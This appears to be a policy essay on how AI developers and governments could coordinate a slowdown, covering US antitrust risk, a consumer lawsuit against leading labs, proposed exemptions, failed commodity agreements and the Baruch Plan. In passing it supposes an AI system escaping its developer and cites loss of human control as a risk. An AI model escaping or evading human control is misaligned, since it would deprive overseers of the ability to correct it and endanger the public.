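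A body created by treaty would face much less antitrust risk. In 1978 an American machinists' union sued OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and its members over the price of oil. The trial court found that the governments were immune because deciding how much of their own oil to produce was a governmental act, not a commercial one. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1981 because it held that judges should not rule on politically sensitive acts of foreign governments. In 2011 another appeals court dismissed suits against oil companies because it could not decide them without judging the producing countries' policies. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed allowing suits against OPEC, without success.

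Governments that jointly capped AI training would have a similar defence. Companies would share that defence only to the extent that they were carrying out the governments' decision. If the companies met to choose the cap and asked ministers to announce it, they would look much more like a private cartel.

### The dispute of 2026

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay saying that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

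Amodei went further in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries and, later, global coordination. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least allowed them. He said officials need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported his call the same day.

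Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Companies can discuss safety tests without a waiver if they stay on that subject, but an agreement on the pace of development might be illegal without one.

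Remarks collected in a legal briefing published by Mondaq show that current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies wanted to keep rivals out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, replied that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and made no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, also thought existing law was sufficient. He offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern and said the department was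 considering guidance.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 7 October 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than a narrow waiver for conversations.

No guidance appears to have followed by early December. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts, who were still debating whether the agencies should issue any. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name them, so the answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common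 each view is.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which they argue reduces the value of a subscription. They seek triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement, and hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

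Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint that relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was coordination, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

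The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to show that the executives agreed to do something. Supporting an essay does not commit a company to holding back a particular model, and a company that pauses after its own system escapes has its own reason to do so. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted in November that Anthropic was still developing more advanced systems. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact among competitors. If the companies have to hand over documents, their notes of those meetings will matter more than anything they posted online.

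The request for a waiver is weaker evidence, since a company may ask because it doesn't know whether its plan is legal. If courts treated such requests as admissions of guilt, companies would stop making them.

The court has so far dealt with a procedural dispute. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to separate the company. The decision leaves open whether the companies had an agreement.

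In November four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide reports that the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health. If the groups won, a court order would require each company to stop, so none would need its competitors' agreement.

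### Does the law forbid safety cooperation?

Antitrust law probably doesn't prohibit most kinds of cooperation on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, helps its members share information about risks. Ferguson, Woodward, Khan and Kanter served under presidents of both parties, and none of them is reported to have called joint safety research illegal. An AI company that refused to compare test methods and cited an antitrust prohibition would be overstating the law.

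The claim is much stronger for joint delays and caps, and the officials' reassurances do little to weaken it. Kanter's remark that the law permits legitimate cooperation does not establish whether an agreement to release models later is legitimate. The agencies' experience with cybersecurity does not resolve this question either, because companies that share a description of a computer virus keep selling their products at the same pace.

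### Does uncertainty deter it?

The best evidence that uncertainty deters cooperation concerns distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another company's model. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. He said distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12 to 18 months to four to six months.

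Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes Meserole's testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in off-the-record discussions. The agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 when they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Both sources have an interest in the outcome, since Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption and the article comes from people who contributed to a bill that would create one. But Meserole named a specific conversation that companies had not held, which is better evidence than a general complaint about legal risk.

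Antitrust lawyers also have good reason to worry when companies work together to prevent distillation, because doing so protects the companies' sales as well as national security. If the companies agreed to refuse service to a customer they suspected of distillation, the customer could call the agreement a boycott.

A cautious company might decline to cooperate even if it would probably win in court. Suppose 20 million customers each pay $240 a year, and a jury might find that a joint delay cost them 5% of that. The damages would be $240 million, or $720 million when tripled. If the company has a 5% chance of losing the full $720 million and would spend $20 million on lawyers, its expected cost of cooperating is $56 million. If cooperating is worth only $30 million to the company, it will refuse, even if the public would gain far more.

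| Legal change | Expected damages | Legal fees | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 million | $20 million | $56 million |
| Single instead of triple damages | $12 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| Guidance that cuts the chance of losing to 1% | $7.2 million | $20 million | $27.2 million |

In this example, single damages would not quite change the company's decision, but clear guidance would. The assumption of a lawsuit is realistic, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* sued six days after Amodei's essay.

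Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to have kept companies away from particular subjects without ending cooperation. Altman's company worked with two competitors for several weeks without an antitrust exemption, while Forum members avoided a discussion about distillation.

### Do companies use antitrust as an excuse?

Companies can take some of the steps they say they want without any agreement with competitors. Holland & Knight notes that this is true of admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Any company can also run longer tests or postpone its own release. Antitrust law is therefore not a valid excuse for failing to do these things.

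A company may be reluctant to act alone on safety because it would lose customers to less careful rivals. Antitrust law can prevent companies from solving this problem together, though it does not create it. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, so removing the legal risk would not guarantee that companies worked together.

Woodward's offer provides a way to test the companies' sincerity. A company could take a detailed plan to the Justice Department, such as a 30-day delay for any model that fails an agreed test of its ability to break into computer networks. If it asked for an exemption but never described the conduct it wanted to protect, there would be more reason to suspect that it was using antitrust risk as an excuse.

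Ferguson instead accused the companies of wanting protection from competitors. Whether a slowdown would protect them depends on who has to obey it. If four leading companies paused and nobody else did, smaller developers would catch up. The leaders would benefit if a law imposed expensive tests on every developer and an antitrust exemption let the largest ones write those tests together. A training cap just above the size of the leaders' existing models would also benefit them, because they could keep selling those models while no newcomer could build a much larger one.

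Ferguson was therefore right to object to combining regulation with exemption. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint about the international side of Amodei's plan, comparing it to a club that drafts its rules before it announces the guest list, Tom's Hardware reported. Amodei has said he wants to keep the American lead over China, which gives both critics some support because it mixes a competitive aim with the safety one. This does not show that the safety concern is insincere. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by giving smaller developers a say in the tests and letting the government, not the leading companies, set any limit that binds others.

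### Ways to provide legal certainty

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. The existing options differ in whom they protect a company against.

| Option | What companies get | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's intentions towards a specific plan | Lawsuits by customers and states |
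| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and, after notification, single damages | Informal contacts and agreements to limit research |
| Policy statement on the 2014 model | Both federal agencies' view of technical sharing | Lawsuits by customers and states, and any agreement on pace |
| Statutory exemption | A defence against private as well as government suits | Proof of purpose, and European law |

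Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and get a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these often take months, which is too slow when researchers have found an urgent danger. But the agencies can move faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The agencies could also approve a procedure in advance, so that researchers would not need a new letter for every vulnerability.

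The letter's main weakness is that it does not bind customers, state governments or a later head of the Antitrust Division. Trump nominated Adam Candeub to that post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), so companies could not assume Woodward's views would last. According to the Mondaq briefing, courts will probably still find agency guidance persuasive, even in private cases.

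The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities also face only single rather than triple damages. This suits a formal project to develop tests, but not an engineer who urgently needs to call a competitor. The act also generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would help little with an agreement to pause AI development.

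The Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement on cybersecurity in 2014, after learning that lawyers were warning companies against sharing information about threats. The agencies said antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of technical details, such as the signature of an attack. They could quickly issue similar guidance on sharing dangerous test results and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. The Mondaq briefing cautions that the 2014 statement does not resolve questions about release dates or the pace of development, which are much closer to the decisions on which companies compete.

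Twenty months after the statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted such sharing from antitrust law. The exemption was temporary, and in February 2026 Congress extended the act only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 provides for something like the government mediation that Amodei requested. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, under official supervision, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Its usual purpose is to increase production, so officials would have to interpret it broadly to cover a slowdown, and a president who opposes restraint would have no reason to try.

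The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), which a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced in July 2026, would create a new antitrust exemption. Its sponsors argue that existing law protects sharing information about cyber threats but offers no equivalent protection for threats from AI (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). The risks the bill covers include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

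Companies could share information and help each other reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the risk and the planned restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

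The purpose test is strict enough to worry an honest company, because a delay that prevents a cyberattack may also save the company money or give it time to improve its product. A jury would have to decide how much those advantages counted. The bill also lacks oversight to protect the public. Companies need only notify the department, not obtain its approval, and the law would keep their notices secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. Its part on sharing information explicitly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets, but the bill doesn't repeat that list for joint delays.

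Congress could correct much of this by protecting only delays triggered by an independent tester's findings, ending each protection after 90 days unless the department renewed it, and requiring the notice to be published once disclosure was safe. Companies would then have a defence for a specific pause, but a general agreement to develop AI more slowly would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

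Even an improved exemption would protect companies mainly in American courts. European regulators could still fine the same companies under Article 101, so a pause covering both markets would need the regulators' approval or a binding rule requiring it. The exemption's list of risks also treats AI development by China as a threat in some cases, which suits an alliance of American companies better than a worldwide scheme.

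## Commodity agreements that collapsed

A commodity agreement is a treaty through which governments manage the price or supply of a raw material. It can restrict a market in ways that antitrust law forbids to companies. Governments used these agreements for tin, coffee, cocoa and several other raw materials from the 1950s to the 1990s. A cap on AI training would also limit the supply of something valuable, so it could run into some of the problems that ended these treaties.

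### How the agreements worked

The economist Christopher Gilbert reviews six commodity agreements, for cocoa, coffee, rubber, sugar, tin and wheat, in a chapter of *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (Prakash, 2011). Both producing and consuming countries joined, unlike in OPEC, whose members are all sellers. Most aimed to keep the price between a floor and a ceiling.

Commodity agreements used two main tools, buffer stocks and export quotas. A buffer stock is a store of the commodity that a manager adds to when the price is low and sells from when it is high. Export quotas limit how much each producing country may sell abroad. The coffee and sugar agreements relied on quotas, the rubber agreement on a buffer stock, and the tin and cocoa agreements on both. Under the early wheat agreements, exporters instead promised to supply wheat up to a maximum price, and importers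 promised to buy it down to a minimum price.

Quotas and buffer stocks differed in who paid for the surplus. Under quotas, producing countries had to store what they could not sell, which gave them a reason to produce less. A buffer stock bought the surplus from them and removed that reason.

Buffer stocks and export quotas worked better against low prices than against high ones. A buffer stock manager with enough money can keep buying at the floor price, but can sell only what has already been bought. Once the stock runs out, the manager can no longer hold the price down. Quotas have the same weakness, because nobody can make a country export more than is profitable.

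The Sixth International Tin Agreement gave producing countries 1,000 votes, divided according to their output, and consuming countries another 1,000, divided according to their use of tin. Some decisions needed two thirds of the votes in each group, so either group could block them. The House of Lords' judgment in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989) sets out these terms.

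Consuming countries wanted stable prices, while producing countries mostly wanted high ones. A 1976 resolution of the UN Conference on Trade and Development called for prices "remunerative and just to producers and equitable to consumers", but did not settle what those prices should be.

### Tin

The first tin agreement took effect in 1956. The International Tin Council, based in London, ran it and its five successors. At first the market price tended to rise, so the council sold its tin at a profit. *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) reports that the price fell below the floor only twice before 1985, both times briefly.

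The council may not deserve all the credit. The United States, which belonged only to the fifth agreement, sold 183,706 tonnes of tin from its strategic stockpile between 1962 and 1989, more than a year's world output. Rogers cites a 1976 study that found these sales did more than the buffer stock to steady the market between 1960 and 1975.

The council's high prices gradually undermined the scheme. They kept open mines whose costs in the 1970s were three times those of the cheapest producers. They also helped Brazil expand production, which was not subject to any limit because Brazil did not join the later agreements. Manufacturers used tin more sparingly or replaced it with other materials. In six large industrial countries, tinplate's share of tin use fell from 39% in 1976 to 28% in 1986. Slower industrial growth in some countries also reduced demand. Between 1978 and 1983 the world produced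 about 110,000 tonnes more tin than it used, even though members were restricting exports.

The sixth agreement began in 1982 with this surplus unresolved. The two largest consumers, the United States and the Soviet Union, stayed out, and so did Bolivia, a major producer. The members planned a buffer stock of 50,000 tonnes, with governments paying for 30,000 and loans covering the rest. A British judge later put its intended value at £500 million. But according to Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, the members' initial contributions equalled only 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million.

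### How long a buffer stock lasts

A council with £500 million could defend a price floor of £8,500 a tonne by buying up to about 58,800 tonnes. If producers supplied 20,000 tonnes a year more than users wanted at that price, the money would last just under three years.

Borrowing can extend that time. Rogers reports that banks lent the real Tin Council 70 to 75% of the value of the tin it pledged as security. The manager could use a loan to buy more tin, pledge that tin and borrow again. The table shows what the members would have left if the price fell to £4,000, assuming loans of 75% of the tin's value and no interest or storage costs.

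| Borrowing | Tin bought | How long the money lasts | Debt | Left after repaying the banks at £4,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58,800 tonnes | 2.9 years | None | £235 million |
| Two rounds | 136,000 tonnes | 6.8 years | £656 million | −£112 million |
| As many rounds as possible | 235,300 tonnes | 11.8 years | £1,500 million | −£559 million |

With unlimited rounds, the council could defend the floor for four times as long, but a 25% fall in price would wipe out all of the members' £500 million. Interest would also shorten the defence. At 10% a year, the full debt would cost £150 million in annual interest, enough to buy another 17,600 tonnes at the floor price.

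Borrowing also makes the eventual fall in price worse. Producers have several more years to invest because of a price that cannot last, so the surplus may grow. When the buying stops, there is a much larger stock of unwanted tin. Banks that hold tin as security may then sell it quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price down further.

### The default of October 1985

Besides borrowing, the tin council's manager had dealers buy tin for the council but hold it in their own names, which kept it out of the official total. He also made unpriced forward sales, promising to deliver tin later at the market price at that time. According to Hansard's *Tin Industry*, Paul Channon, the British trade secretary, told Parliament in 1986 that these sales had reached 60,000 tonnes. Every £1,000 fall in the price per tonne would therefore cost the council £60 million, so it could no longer lower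 its floor price without large losses.

Channon said the member governments had known nothing about the sales until after the collapse. Britain had asked for better controls, but it had only 4 to 5% of the votes and other members did not support it. He was partly defending his department against a parliamentary committee that blamed it. But the council twice refused to let Britain give the committee the council's papers, which suggests that secrecy was a real problem.

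On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it could not pay its debts. Its gross commitments exceeded £800 million, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1986). Britain was willing to contribute £50 million on top of its share of about 4%, but talks with the creditors broke down in March 1986. By that summer tin cost well under £4,000 a tonne, less than half the price the council had supported.

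The banks and metal brokers sued the member governments. They argued that the council was only a name under which its members traded, that the members had guaranteed its debts, or that it had acted as their agent. In October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected all these arguments. British law treated the council as a legal person separate from its 24 members, so only the council owed the money. The judges also held that British courts could not enforce a treaty that Parliament had not made part of British law.

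Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered a "grave injustice". He said the governments should pay in proportion to their contributions to the stock. The governments settled with the creditors for £182.5 million in 1990.

### Coffee

The coffee agreements depended on importing countries to enforce them. Each exporting member had a quota for sales to importing members, which refused coffee that lacked a certificate from the International Coffee Organization, even though the scheme could make their own coffee more expensive. Gilbert suggests two reasons the United States accepted this in 1962. After the Cuban revolution, Washington may have wanted to support the incomes of friendly Latin American countries. American coffee roasters may also have cared more about reliable supplies than about price.

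The 1983 coffee agreement set a target price of $1.15 to $1.50 a pound, according to the US Senate Finance Committee. The International Coffee Organization (ICO) cut quotas when the price was low and raised them when it was high. In February 1986, with coffee at about $1.80, it suspended quotas under a rule that applied once the price had stayed above $1.5008 for 45 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ICO Moves to Halt Soaring Prices* (1986).

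The International Coffee Agreement's quotas reflected past market shares. When drinkers in member countries turned to mild arabica coffee in the 1980s, the quotas kept the countries that grew it from selling them much more. These growers sold the excess at large discounts to non-members in eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, which angered importers paying full price. Brazil's shrinking share of world production and stocks made quotas even harder to negotiate, according to *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988).

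The coffee quotas ended on 4 July 1989. The World Bank attributes this to Viet Nam's rise as a major exporter. But Gilbert dates that rise to the early 1990s, so it can explain their end only if members saw it coming. He gives more weight to declining support for the quotas. As the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to help its Latin American allies through higher coffee prices. Brazil had come to believe that the controls mainly benefited its own coffee bureaucracy.

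Exporters then sold the stocks they had been holding back. In 1992 the coffee price fell to its lowest in 20 years, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli 2015). But Gilbert calculates that the typical variation in monthly prices fell from 23.6% of the average in the three years before the quotas ended to 10.7% in the three years after.

### Cocoa

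Governments concluded the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* in Geneva that November, and it came into force provisionally in August 1981. Its main tool was a buffer stock. Ivory Coast, the largest producer, refused to join because it thought the price range was too low, while the United States, the largest consumer, thought it was too high.

The manager of the cocoa agreement was supposed to keep the price of cocoa between $1.10 and $1.50 a pound. He bought about 100,000 tonnes, worth roughly $240 million at the floor price, and ran out of money in early 1982 with cocoa still below the floor. The treaty allowed him to buy 250,000 tonnes, but the members had not provided enough money for that. The agreement formally lasted until September 1986.

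Ivory Coast, the largest cocoa producer, joined the next agreement, which also failed. By 1988 a glut had pushed cocoa to its lowest price in more than 12 years, and the 17 producing and 20 consuming members still could not agree on what price to defend, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cocoa Prices Fall to 12-Year Low*.

Gilbert compared each commodity's price with the prices of other raw materials before and after the controls ended. In the table, 100 is the commodity's relative price in the last year of control.

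| Commodity | First year after | Second year after | Fifth year after | Average of the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 56 | 51 | 45 | 41 |
| Coffee | 64 | 67 | 78 | 115 |
| Cocoa | 66 | 56 | 61 | 67 |

These figures suggest that the agreements raised prices, although released stocks and new suppliers also contributed to the price falls. Gilbert found little evidence that the agreements made prices steadier. He also disputed the common view that such schemes are bound to break down. Only the tin agreement collapsed, after working fairly well for about 25 years. Governments let the others lapse because they no longer thought the benefits justified the cost.

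### Outsiders and substitutes

Gilbert and Rogers wrote about crops and metals, so their findings apply to AI only by inference. A compute cap and a shared chip reserve are two possible schemes similar enough to commodity agreements to compare. For the reserve, governments would jointly buy a buffer stock of AI chips, either to keep surplus chips out of secret projects or to lend to members that need them.

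A cap on large training runs would benefit countries that did not join, much as the tin agreement benefited Brazil. If members' models stopped improving, customers would pay more for a better model from a non-member country. Something like the discounted coffee sales would probably happen too, because chips that members could no longer use for large training runs might become cheaper, and their owners could rent them to developers in non-member countries. The pressure to do so would be weaker than it was for coffee, because owners could also use the chips to run finished models for paying customers.

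Outsiders would find it harder to enter AI than tin. Brazil needed only ore and mines, while a new AI developer needs chips from a handful of manufacturers. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries all joined an agreement, they could deny outsiders the chips needed to compete. China's membership becomes more important as its chip industry grows.

A compute cap would need much wider compliance than a commodity agreement, because a single outsider that trains a dangerous model can defeat the cap's purpose, while producers outside a tin agreement only make tin cheaper. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, a 1986 article in the British journal *IDS Bulletin*, concluded that commodity agreements can survive only if they control a high share of production. The World Bank puts the tin agreement members' average share at about 65% of world output, which was enough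 to raise prices for long periods.

Substitutes are probably a bigger problem for compute than they were for tin. Manufacturers took years to replace tin, while AI developers find ways to use less compute every year, and a cap would give them another reason to do so. They could also improve a trained model by using more compute to answer each question, which a cap on training compute alone would not prevent.

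Members could respond by lowering the cap, but automatic adjustments caused disputes in the rubber agreement. Its price band moved with past market prices, and producing countries still objected whenever this lowered the floor. They eventually decided that a band that followed the market so closely did little for them, and Malaysia, Thailand and Sri Lanka gave notice to leave. An AI formula would cause similar disputes if each reduction took a product away from one country's companies but not another's.

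### Quotas and diverging interests

Past shares would be an even worse basis for quotas in AI than they were in coffee. If governments divided a worldwide training allowance according to each country's current AI computing power, the United States would get about three quarters, China about 15%, and all other countries together about a tenth. Any country that expected to grow would have reason to object at once, and the leading countries would resist every later revision.

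A ceiling on each training run avoids this problem because no country needs an allotment. Ten companies in any country could each train a model just below the ceiling. The ceiling would still affect countries unequally if only one of them had a company ready to exceed it. Chip quotas, such as the national limits the Biden administration set for most countries in 2025, are closer to the coffee system and would probably cause the same quarrels.

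In the cocoa dispute, Ivory Coast and the United States both had an interest in an orderly market but disagreed about the right price. Governments could similarly agree that some AI systems are too dangerous to build and still disagree about the compute limit, because where it is set affects how much of its lead the front-runner keeps. Requiring separate majorities, as the tin agreement did, would keep either group, countries with frontier developers or countries without them, from being outvoted by the other, but it would also let either group block a stricter limit after an accident.

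A treaty can depend heavily on one powerful member's motives, as the coffee agreement did. If the United States accepted a cap on compute mainly to manage its rivalry with China, it might lose interest when that rivalry changed, even if AI had become more dangerous.

### Money and liability

A compute cap needs money for inspectors but not for buying up a surplus. A chip reserve would need a lot of money, and its assets would lose value much faster than tin. Suppose governments bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 billion, and the price of computing fell by 30% a year. After three years the chips would be worth about $1 billion through ordinary depreciation alone. If the governments had borrowed 75% of the purchase price, after one year they would owe $2.25 billion on chips worth $2.1 billion. Regular purchases by the reserve would also encourage manufacturers to build more factories,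 much as the Tin Council's purchases kept mines open.

A reserve that rented out its chips would recover some of this money and could help members with little computing power of their own. It would work better as a shared computing service than as a way to control the world's supply.

A different kind of unfunded promise could weaken a cap. Countries might agree not to build advanced AI in exchange for access to other members' models or for future payments. The cocoa manager ran out of money, so these countries have good reason to ask for payment in advance. The tin default is also a reason to strictly limit the body's borrowing and to require regular audits that every member can read.

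The House of Lords ruling matters even to a body that never borrows. If a treaty let a company sue an AI body over a leaked model, the body might have no money to pay, and a court could still find that the member governments owed nothing. The right to sue would be worth little without a compensation fund or an explicit government guarantee. The judges also noted that if members were fully liable, creditors would in practice collect everything from Britain, which hosted the council. A government that offered to host an AI body would want the treaty to divide liability among the members.

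### Safety is a different aim from price

Members of a commodity agreement could see its benefits in their export earnings. A successful AI cap would produce no such income, and nobody would see the accidents it prevented, so governments might lose interest even sooner. But tin producers and consumers were arguing over how to divide money, whereas every country would benefit if nobody built an uncontrollable system.

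The aim also affects how long an agreement has to last. Gilbert found that the distortions caused by export quotas grew with time. A cap meant to last five years, while researchers work on a specific danger, would have less time to cause them. But ending the cap could be dangerous. Coffee exporters sold their accumulated stocks when the quotas ended, and AI developers would similarly have accumulated chips and better methods. They could then immediately train far larger models, so a cap might need to rise in steps instead of expiring.

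Shared testing avoids most of these problems because it doesn't limit output. Countries that stay out can't profit from prices that members raise by restricting supply, and members have no quotas to divide. Many commodity organisations have only ever collected information and supported research, and Gilbert considers that work valuable. The International Coffee Organization adopted a new agreement without quotas in 1994 and still exists. But its members share figures on harvests and trade, which are far less sensitive than the results of tests on an unreleased AI model.

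## Regulatory and arms-control agreements that failed

The commodity agreements operated for some years, but none of the four agreements below has taken effect. Negotiators of the first could not agree on a veto or on who should make the first concession. The second lost support in the country that proposed it. The third failed when one government decided that inspections would reveal too much and detect too few violations. Governments have twice postponed the fourth, after the United States threatened the countries that supported it.

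### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. That March, a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed that a UN authority own the mines and plants that could supply a bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version on 14 June.

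Baruch's speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the authority could run plants that produced bomb material, anyone else running one would be in violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the plant was for. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise a secret programme. The closest proposal for AI is the multinational consortium that would develop advanced systems while its members banned such work elsewhere.

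Baruch's most disputed addition would have stopped the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their Charter veto to block penalties for atomic violations. He wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that there would be no time for long discussions, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. Delegates applauded the speech, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

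The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A working control system, with an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| End of the American bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The international authority runs them | National governments keep them |
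| Punishment | No veto for violators | National law, and a Security Council with the veto |

The order of steps in each plan would have left one side vulnerable. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and factories while the United States still had bombs and was making more. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the American sequence as a hidden veto for Washington, which could have collected the information and then abandoned the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its raw materials, and that the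 plan required it to show both at once.

When each government fears that the other will take its concessions and walk out, they can sometimes solve the problem by taking turns. Suppose each side's concessions are worth 10 to the other, and a completed agreement is worth 3 to each. A government that has received everything and given nothing is 10 ahead, so it gains more by walking out than by finishing. If the two sides alternate in four equal instalments, neither is ever more than 2.5 ahead, so both prefer to finish. This works only for concessions that can be divided, such as dismantling bombs. It does not work for revealing where atomic plants are, because a rival that knows their location can bomb them.

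The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, as long as they belonged to the Security Council system, according to documents from his files that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. One of Stalin's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed all verification. But in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he never stopped it.

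On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's main demands by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable sent that day by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council system, that its treatment of the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should come first. Some histories date the vote to 31 December, the date of the letter that sent the report to the Security Council, or say the vote took place in the Council itself.

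The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Council. In the Council's debate in early 1947, Gromyko also objected on grounds of sovereignty, saying that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. A history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by then, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

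Historians disagree about how much Baruch's approach mattered. His critics, then and since, have said that his fight over the veto had little value, because a Security Council veto would not stop other countries from responding, even by war, if a great power broke the treaty. Baruch also left himself little room to give way by presenting the veto issue to the American public as essential. On this view, a better negotiator might have come closer to an agreement.

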